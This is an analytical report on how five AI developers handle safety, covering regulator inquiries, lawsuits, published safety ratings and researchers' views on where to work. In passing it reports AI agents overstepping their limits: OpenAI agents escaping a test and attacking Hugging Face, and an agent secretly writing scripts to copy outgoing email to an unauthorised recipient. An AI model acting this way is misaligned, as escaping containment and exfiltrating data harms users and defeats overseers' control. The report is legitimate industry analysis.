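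Google and Meta haven't said how many runs they reviewed, or whether they reviewed any beyond the ones Irregular told them about. OpenAI and Anthropic have gone further. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the two companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Judging companies by the number of incidents they disclose would therefore make the ones that search most thoroughly look the least safe.

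### The regulators arrive

Official attention has fallen mainly on the two stand-alone developers. The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It is examining whether they broke laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, and it took its first steps before the Hugging Face disclosure, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The incidents therefore didn't start the investigation, although they gave the FTC much more to look into.

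On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, with demands to third parties to follow, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reported that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and that the agency plans to question top executives. Such investigations often last more than a year, so an outcome is unlikely before late 2027. The inquiry also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). That could make outside evaluators more careful about what they write down or which companies they agree to examine.

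OpenAI also faces lawsuits from about a dozen states. Eight sued together in October, and California followed on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of an agent but told investigators about more than 80. These cases occurred during testing, and not all were attacks. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on these claims.

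California is seeking small fines of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order restricting how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than the money.

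Pressure from outside has also made OpenAI publish more. In mid-September it released a framework for reporting incidents, along with six cases it hadn't disclosed before. On 18 November, two days after California sued, it described an agent that had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. The report may have been due anyway, so its timing is weak evidence that the lawsuit prompted it.

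California used OpenAI's own disclosures to build its case, which gives lawyers at every lab the same reason for silence that Meta's lawyers had over its child-safety research. But California's central complaint is that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its testing was, and OpenAI could have avoided the gap between the 27 cases it published and the more than 80 it reported to investigators by publishing them all.

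## Published safety ratings of the five companies

Several nonprofits and university groups score AI companies on what each one publishes, promises and can show it has done, rather than by counting incidents. Because these ratings put the companies on one scale, they allow a simple test of whether ownership predicts a company's score.

### Who does the rating

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest rating. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and the Summer 2026 edition was still the latest in early December. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, using company documents, press reports, safety benchmarks and a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta answered the survey, but xAI didn't.

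Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, then graded nine companies from A to F. Each expert graded the areas closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by 0.3.

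| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) | 0.65 (F) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
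| Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Safety research papers, 2023 to May 2026 | 46 | 28 | 40 | 9 | 0 |

Apart from ties, the five companies rank in the same order in all six graded areas. A single habit, such as a willingness to publish, may have affected every grade, or the experts' general opinion of each company may have influenced all its grades. Either way, the six grades are not independent evidence.

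The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower, because it scores only what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. The team had made several indicators harder to meet (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), which may explain some of the drop.

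xAI scored 14 out of 100, among the lowest results in the index's history, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. It had disclosed nothing about its training data, its models' risks or what it did to reduce them. The score is for Grok 3, which xAI released a year before SpaceX bought it, so the sale can't explain it.

Scores on this index also depend partly on who prepares the submission, because a company can point to facts about itself that outsiders would miss. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), Google, OpenAI and Meta wrote their own submissions, while the index team prepared those for Anthropic and xAI.

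SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the "safety frameworks" area, but its own panel decides the grades.

### Whether ownership predicts the score

Comparing the two kinds of company requires deciding where xAI belongs, so the table below averages the overall results with xAI in each group. The first two rows use the published scores, and the last two convert the overall letter grades back into points.

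| Method | xAI counted as | Stand-alone average | Conglomerate average | Stand-alone lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Stand-alone | 1.86 | 1.66 | 0.20 |
| Published scores | Conglomerate | 2.47 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| Letter grades | Stand-alone | 1.43 | 1.65 | −0.22 |
| Letter grades | Conglomerate | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.05 |

Moving xAI from the stand-alone group to the conglomerate group raises the stand-alone average by about 0.61 and lowers the conglomerate average by about 0.34, so the stand-alone lead grows nearly sixfold. If the averages are based on letter grades and xAI counts as stand-alone, the conglomerates come out ahead, because xAI's F counts as zero instead of the 0.65 it scored.

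Scores differ more within the groups than between them. If xAI counts as stand-alone, that group's scores run from 0.65 to 2.66, a range ten times as large as its lead over the conglomerates. If xAI counts as part of a conglomerate, the conglomerates' scores span 1.36 points, more than the stand-alone developers' lead of 1.14. But both stand-alone developers then rank above all three conglomerate labs, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

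The first grouping fits the evidence better, because the experts were mostly grading xAI as it was before SpaceX bought it. SpaceX had owned xAI for only four months when the institute stopped collecting material. xAI's risk framework dates from August 2025, the panel looked at Grok 4.1, a 2025 model, and the sexualised images that lowered xAI's "current harms" grade came before the sale.

The other four companies in the index further weaken the case that ownership explains the scores. Alibaba Cloud (0.87) belongs to a conglomerate. Z.ai (0.88), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) are roughly stand-alone, though DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Across all nine companies, the stand-alone developers lead by 0.11 if xAI counts as part of a conglomerate and trail by 0.19 if it doesn't. The comparison is crude, since three of the four are Chinese and work under different rules. But it suggests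 that Anthropic and OpenAI score well for reasons that most other stand-alone developers don't share.

### Governance, whistleblowing and research

Anthropic has its biggest lead over OpenAI in governance. One of the four governance indicators measures whether a company's legal structure puts safety above profit. The evidence sheet describes Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation in detail, but for Google DeepMind and Meta it contains little more than "for-profit company". An ordinary subsidiary can hardly score well on that indicator, so part of the stand-alone developers' lead in governance comes from how the index defines good governance.

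Scores for whistleblowing policies differ less by ownership. The institute scored each policy on 29 criteria, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company names the kinds of retaliation it forbids. Google scored 5.6, between Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. However, only Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies, and Google's score is based largely on its survey answers.

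The detailed scores show how uneven the policies are. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months, while Anthropic got no points for either. Only Meta got points for training its staff. None of the five got points for checking for retaliation after an investigation ends.

A policy is also weak evidence of how a company treats people who complain. The panel thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta fell short of their policies. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature for ChatGPT, though the company gave sexual discrimination as its reason. Meta obtained an arbitration order against a former director who had written a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty each time she breaches the order. The institute knew of no reported retaliation at Anthropic, though Anthropic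 is younger and much smaller than Google or Meta.

The institute also counted each company's safety papers, building on a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept until mid-2025. The list includes work on subjects such as interpretability and dangerous-capability evaluations. Google DeepMind had 40 papers, well ahead of OpenAI. If xAI counts as stand-alone, the stand-alone developers average 24.7 papers and the conglomerates 24.5. If it counts as part of a conglomerate, the averages are 37 and 16.3. DeepMind published 13 safety papers in 2023, 11 in 2024, nine in 2025 and seven in the first five months of 2026, so the stricter vetting that the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 doesn't seem to have cut its safety output much. The count gives minor and major papers equal weight and leaves out research that companies don't publish.

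Stand-alone developers and conglomerates differ most clearly in whether they publish the instructions they give their models. Anthropic publishes both its system prompts (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything) and a long description of how Claude should behave. OpenAI publishes only a description of intended behaviour, and xAI has published some system prompts. Google and Meta had published neither by June, though Meta had promised a description. Large legal departments could explain the conglomerates' reluctance, but among 37 indicators, a perfect split between three companies and two should occasionally appear by chance even if ownership doesn't matter. xAI also started publishing its prompts only after two embarrassing incidents in 2025 involving unauthorised changes to them.

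### How the safety frameworks compare

The panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. It defines risk tiers, names an officer responsible for the policy, and requires an outside review of some risk reports. But the panel blamed Anthropic for weakening frameworks "across the board" when it dropped its promise to pause.

The reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. The company also has no written duty to tell any outside body when a model crosses its threshold for unacceptable risk. They credited DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels developed by the research organisation RAND, but couldn't tell which group at Google could stop a release that executives wanted. The reviewers thought Meta analysed threats well in general but covered chemical and biological weapons poorly, and they noted that its board has no stated power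 over releases. xAI's framework has some numerical limits, but it doesn't name anyone who must act when a model exceeds them.

Companies of both kinds have weakened their commitments to pause. In its first framework, Google said it "would" put development or deployment on hold if its safeguards weren't ready. In the second version, it said its response "may" involve a hold, and the current version, from April 2026, contains no such commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also loosened their promises. In the panel's view, every developer with a framework now allows itself to apply the rules less strictly if competitors don't apply similar ones.

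### Scores after a change of owner or structure

xAI is the only one of the five that changed owner between the last two editions, and its rating fell. In December 2025 it ranked fourth of eight companies, two places above Meta, as Fortune (2025) reported. In the summer it ranked seventh of nine, and its grade had dropped from D to F.

The fall probably has little to do with SpaceX. The institute added two indicators to the "current harms" area, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and both counted against xAI. One member of the panel was new. xAI also answered the survey in December but not in the summer. The summer survey came after the sale, but xAI could just as easily have left it unanswered because the few safety staff who might have filled it in had left.

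Meta rose from D to D+ in the same period, without a change of owner. OpenAI fell from C+ to C after its restructuring in October 2025, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the C+ threshold, and the text of the index lists its grade as C+ in one place and C in another. Anthropic's listing and the reshuffle at DeepMind came too late for this edition. The next edition will be the first to cover them, but it will also cover the agent incidents, which affected four of the five companies at once.

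### Objections to the ratings

Ratings like these may reward companies more for publishing about safety than for practicing it well. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell a company with poor safety work from one that doesn't describe its work, that it can't check companies' claims, and that it may undervalue things that are hard to document, such as a cautious culture. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use.

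In a short summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says that publication is part of the purpose. It wants to make companies' practices visible and comparable, so that concern for their reputation counterbalances the pressure to put profit first. This is a reasonable aim for a campaign, but it makes the scores a weaker measure of how much influence a safety team has.

In summer 2026, the index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI tested its models so broadly. Within days of publication, OpenAI's agents escaped from one of those tests and attacked Hugging Face. The reviewers had criticised the whole industry for a related weakness, neglecting the risks of models that companies use internally, but readers had no reason to expect from the grades that the year's worst incident would happen at OpenAI.

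Another complaint is that some raters are also campaigners. The Future of Life Institute describes its work on its home page as "fighting for a human future" and asks visitors to take action. One of its 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on superintelligence. This indicator can't have separated the five companies' scores much, since none of their leaders endorsed the statement. The institute replies that independent experts without conflicts of interest give the grades, but it chose those experts, and several have campaigned on AI risk. The institute publishes the evidence the panel saw, so critics can check whether a grade seems fair.

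Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework doesn't suit the way it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The French company mainly releases models that anyone can download. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" and that it hadn't answered the survey. The transparency index has a possible conflict of interest because Klyman, one of its lead researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finished all the scores by then and that another member of the team reviewed his contributions.

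Conglomerates are also harder to rate, because a research lab may be very different from its parent company's products. The safety index grades "Google DeepMind" but uses material from all of Google, such as its code of conduct and lawsuits over the chatbot company Character.AI. One reviewer marked Meta down for a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. A company that runs social networks therefore has more ways to lose points than one that sells only models.

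The index also omits much of what the conglomerates' products do. Its benchmarks test each company's main model, so they wouldn't catch a health summary in Google Search that leaves out a patient's age, or a Muse agent that reveals a user's address. One of the institute's reviewers called this part of the index "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute plans to widen it. For now, a good grade for DeepMind reflects the work of the people who build Gemini more than the decisions of the managers who put it into Search.

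## What safety researchers say about the choice

Ratings are based mostly on what companies publish. People deciding where to work also want to know how much a safety researcher can change from inside a company. Researchers have debated this publicly for some time, mostly about Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The case for joining DeepMind

In 2024 the alignment researcher Mark Xu argued that too many safety researchers were going to Anthropic and too few to DeepMind. He thought DeepMind needed a strong safety team because it had a lot of talent and its own computers, and so could plausibly build the smartest models. Anthropic rented its computers and would be in trouble if a supplier such as Amazon set up a competing lab and stopped renting to it. Xu also thought Anthropic had the stronger safety culture, which made it a more pleasant place to work. He suspected that this drew safety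 researchers there even when they could do more good at DeepMind.

Location had become a weaker reason to prefer Anthropic because DeepMind had recently started a safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area. Xu had also heard secondhand that many people joined Anthropic without considering DeepMind. He credited Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at DeepMind, with inspiring the post, so the argument came partly from someone recruiting for DeepMind.

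A formula makes Xu's reasoning easier to test. If doubling a safety team always improves a lab's safety by the same amount, the value of one more researcher is proportional to p × k / n, where p is the chance that the lab builds the first really dangerous model, k is how much each safety researcher can influence the lab, and n is the number of safety researchers it already has. Suppose DeepMind has 40 (the middle of the 2024 estimate) and Anthropic has 120 (an invented figure). If the labs are otherwise equal, the next researcher does three times as much good at DeepMind. Anthropic is the better choice only if p × k is more than three times as high there.

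People who replied to Xu mostly disputed k. One guessed that Anthropic gave each safety researcher much more compute and that a smaller company was easier to influence. Xu conceded that work at DeepMind involved more politics and bureaucracy. Someone else pointed out that strong researchers may achieve more when many work together, in which case a bigger team wouldn't make the next hire less useful.

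The answer also depends on how safety failures happen. If a lab's safeguards can catch one another's mistakes, an extra researcher helps even at a careless company. If one weak part is enough to cause a failure, the researcher achieves little unless the rest of the company is careful too, which favours joining the most careful company.

Xu thought the choice between these two labs mattered less than whether to work for a leading AI developer at all. He worried that the public might later see developers' staff as "corrupted", for example after an AI disaster. A member of DeepMind's Bay Area team replied that Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes had left such companies for nonprofits, and Christiano had then moved to government, without apparent damage to their reputations. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, a forum post, goes further than Xu and argues that even supposedly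 good companies might lock in their own values.

### How the argument looks at the end of 2026

Anthropic is far richer than it was in 2024, and Amazon didn't cut it off. But it still rents most of its computers from competitors and ran short of compute in the third quarter of 2026, so Xu's worry about renting is still partly justified.

DeepMind's lead in talent looks less secure. The lab missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, Demis Hassabis gave up running it, and Jeff Dean left Google. If DeepMind were half as likely as Anthropic to build the first dangerous model, its threefold advantage in the formula would shrink to 1.5 times.

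Computing power may come to matter more than headcount. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's alignment team, has compared using AI for alignment research to hiring more staff. If AI systems do much of this research, a lab's safety work will depend largely on how much compute its leaders set aside for it. Google has plenty of compute, but its safety staff would have to compete for it with Gemini and cloud customers.

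It is hard to check whether researchers prefer Anthropic for comfort. Part of the imbalance may come from the number of jobs available. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Shah recorded in December 2025, noted that DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepMind's alignment team was advertising for staff again by July 2026. By then Alex Turner, the only member of the Bay Area team Xu had named, had resigned over Google's Pentagon agreement.

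### Whether a safety team can change DeepMind

Raymond Arnold, who said he had spent at least tens of hours studying the cultures of DeepMind and Anthropic and trying to influence them, thought DeepMind was "too intractably far gone". In his view, a company's decision-making processes are fake by default, and its leaders follow ordinary incentives regardless of the formal process. He thought DeepMind was too large and complex to fix. Anthropic also fell short of his standard, but he thought it was close enough that the right staff might make a difference.

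Arnold said that to persuade him Anthropic had passed his threshold, its leaders would have to explain publicly why the danger is so hard to deal with and plan to call, in at least some circumstances, for a worldwide shutdown lasting 20 years or more. They have since done a fair amount of the explaining, but they haven't committed to calling for anything like that shutdown.

Shah has given the fullest public answer from inside DeepMind, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He stressed that he was speaking for himself. Asked whether his team could veto a model, he said its role was "advisory" and that if Sundar Pichai disagreed with a recommendation, Pichai's decision would stand. Shah takes concerns to his manager, Anca Dragan, who also co-led Gemini's post-training, the stage that shapes how a trained model behaves. If she agrees, she can recommend against a launch.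 Shah thought a veto would be unhealthy because it would treat the safety team and the company as adversaries.

Shah prefers to think of AI companies as "apathetic". DeepMind's Gemini must meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, answering quickly and speaking many languages. A change that improves safety can make it worse at any of the others, so the company makes only a few such changes at a time. Shah agrees with Arnold that DeepMind is hard to change, but he blames engineering and busy colleagues more than fake processes.

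Shah's explanation implies that outsiders can have some influence if they make a change easy to adopt. He said DeepMind was most likely to use a new test, dataset or monitor that solved a real problem without slowing the model down. The outside work he found most useful was Redwood Research's on AI control, which aims to keep a model from causing harm even if it is misaligned. But Arnold was more concerned with decisions where a company had something to lose, such as the Pentagon agreement, which hundreds of employees failed to stop.

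Launch dates also limit the time the safety team has for testing. Shah said the company tries to release a finished model as soon as it can, which creates a strong incentive to make tests quick. His team can ask for more time, but "it's not an infinite amount".

Shah said he trusted Google's promises more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's because Google was "paranoid" about committing itself to anything. He thought the strong wording of Anthropic's first policy had never really bound the company. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause less than three months later, which supports his view. But Google also dropped its commitment to hold back models and published Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card late, so its caution about making promises doesn't seem to have made it much better at keeping them.

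DeepMind used to survey its researchers about AI risk. Shah says that when it asked what had changed their minds about safety, all but one or so named an improvement in what models could do, such as the release of GPT-4. He gave no figures, but the answers suggest that a rival's product persuaded DeepMind's researchers more than their safety colleagues did. No published survey appears to compare staff across the five companies.

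### What people blamed when they left

Most of the researchers who resigned publicly in 2026 blamed something other than the form of their company.

| Who left | Employer | When | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | June | The Pentagon agreement |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind | August | The industry is moving faster than safety research |
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind | September | The same |
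| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September | Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other |
| David Robinson | OpenAI | After July | Rushed launches |

Only Turner's complaint has much to do with a parent company, and OpenAI signed a similar agreement without one.

Coxon's statement got by far the most attention, with over 150 million views on X within two days, according to Fortune (2026). He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports his complaint that the two companies were too focused on beating each other. Coxon had spent three years on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so he is a better witness to how fast the companies move than to how they treat their safety teams.

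He told Mills that he had left two months before any of his shares vested. Giving up the money is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but use milder words with the press, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. NDTV quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and that he thought the risk from present models was low.

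Few companies would welcome such a remark from a senior employee weeks before publishing a prospectus, so the remark gives some support to Xu's view of Anthropic's culture. But Anthropic has always presented itself as worried about AI, and its prospectus contained similar warnings. Public criticism of a particular release by an employee would be a stronger test of that culture. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had mostly escaped such rebukes until Coxon resigned, and critics had mostly targeted OpenAI.

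### Who signed the July letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow down automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. A copy of the list of signatories made that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, including anonymous ones.

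| Employer | Signers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

No signer listed xAI as an employer. The number of signers had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to Fortune (2026), and Willison later put it at 1,324.

Three-quarters of the original signers worked at the two stand-alone developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google and Meta employ far more people. More of the two developers' staff may be worried, but it was also easier for them to sign. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that both companies officially endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording.

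Safety leaders at the conglomerates also signed the open letter, including Dragan and Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But by a rough count, about a third of Google's signers withheld their names, compared with about a quarter of Anthropic's. This fits Sofia Liguori's claim that people at DeepMind feared retaliation, but staff may also have felt safer giving their names at a company whose chief executive had signed.

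The signers' comments are more informative than the totals, because staff at both kinds of company described the same pressure. Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to constrain all the labs "to minimize their work on catastrophic risks". Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to "sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months". His colleague Grace Atwood wrote that safety got brief, well-meant attention before everyone returned to the race. Engels, Chughtai, Coxon and Robinson all signed the statement before they resigned.

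### Daily conditions

Safety staff have published much less about their daily work than about the risks of AI. The most direct comparison of their access to resources is second-hand. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* says that safety researchers the author knows at DeepMind find it harder to get resources or permission. The article also used an AI model to sort the companies' publications by title and concluded that OpenAI did better than its reputation suggested. This method was crude because it compared posts on OpenAI's and Anthropic's blogs with DeepMind's full index of papers.

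The work also differs. Shah said that over the previous year or two his team had begun to need people who would "do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it. A researcher who mainly wants to publish may therefore be happier elsewhere, even apart from DeepMind's stricter vetting of papers.

Pay affects what people are willing to say, especially at Anthropic, whose share value depends almost entirely on Claude. Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which implies that colleagues who stayed still had something to gain.

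Job security seems to depend more on the company than on its ownership. OpenAI and Meta have both broken up safety teams, while Google has tended to move its safety staff between departments. Researchers with rare skills can find another job quickly, so they may worry more about losing their team than their salary.

### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Former employees can speak more freely than current ones, but those who leave contented for a better job rarely write long posts about it. Public statements therefore make every lab look worse than its average employee would describe it, and the labs with the most articulate former employees look worst. Current employees may owe their employer confidentiality, which Arnold recognised when he wrote that Shah and Nanda probably couldn't say anything in public that would change his mind about DeepMind.

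Researchers also choose employers they already agree with. Shah thinks that catastrophic misalignment is plausible but unlikely and that firm commitments are a mistake, and he works for a company that avoids making them. Hubinger thinks the danger is much greater, and he works for a company that says so to investors. Both men may have formed their opinions independently of their employers, but their different levels of worry can't show which lab is safer.

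The most useful account would come from someone who had done safety work at both kinds of company and owned no shares in either. Coxon gave up his shares, but both of his employers were stand-alone developers and he didn't work on safety. Turner had firsthand knowledge of DeepMind's safety work, but his long public account is about Google and doesn't describe working at Anthropic in comparable detail.
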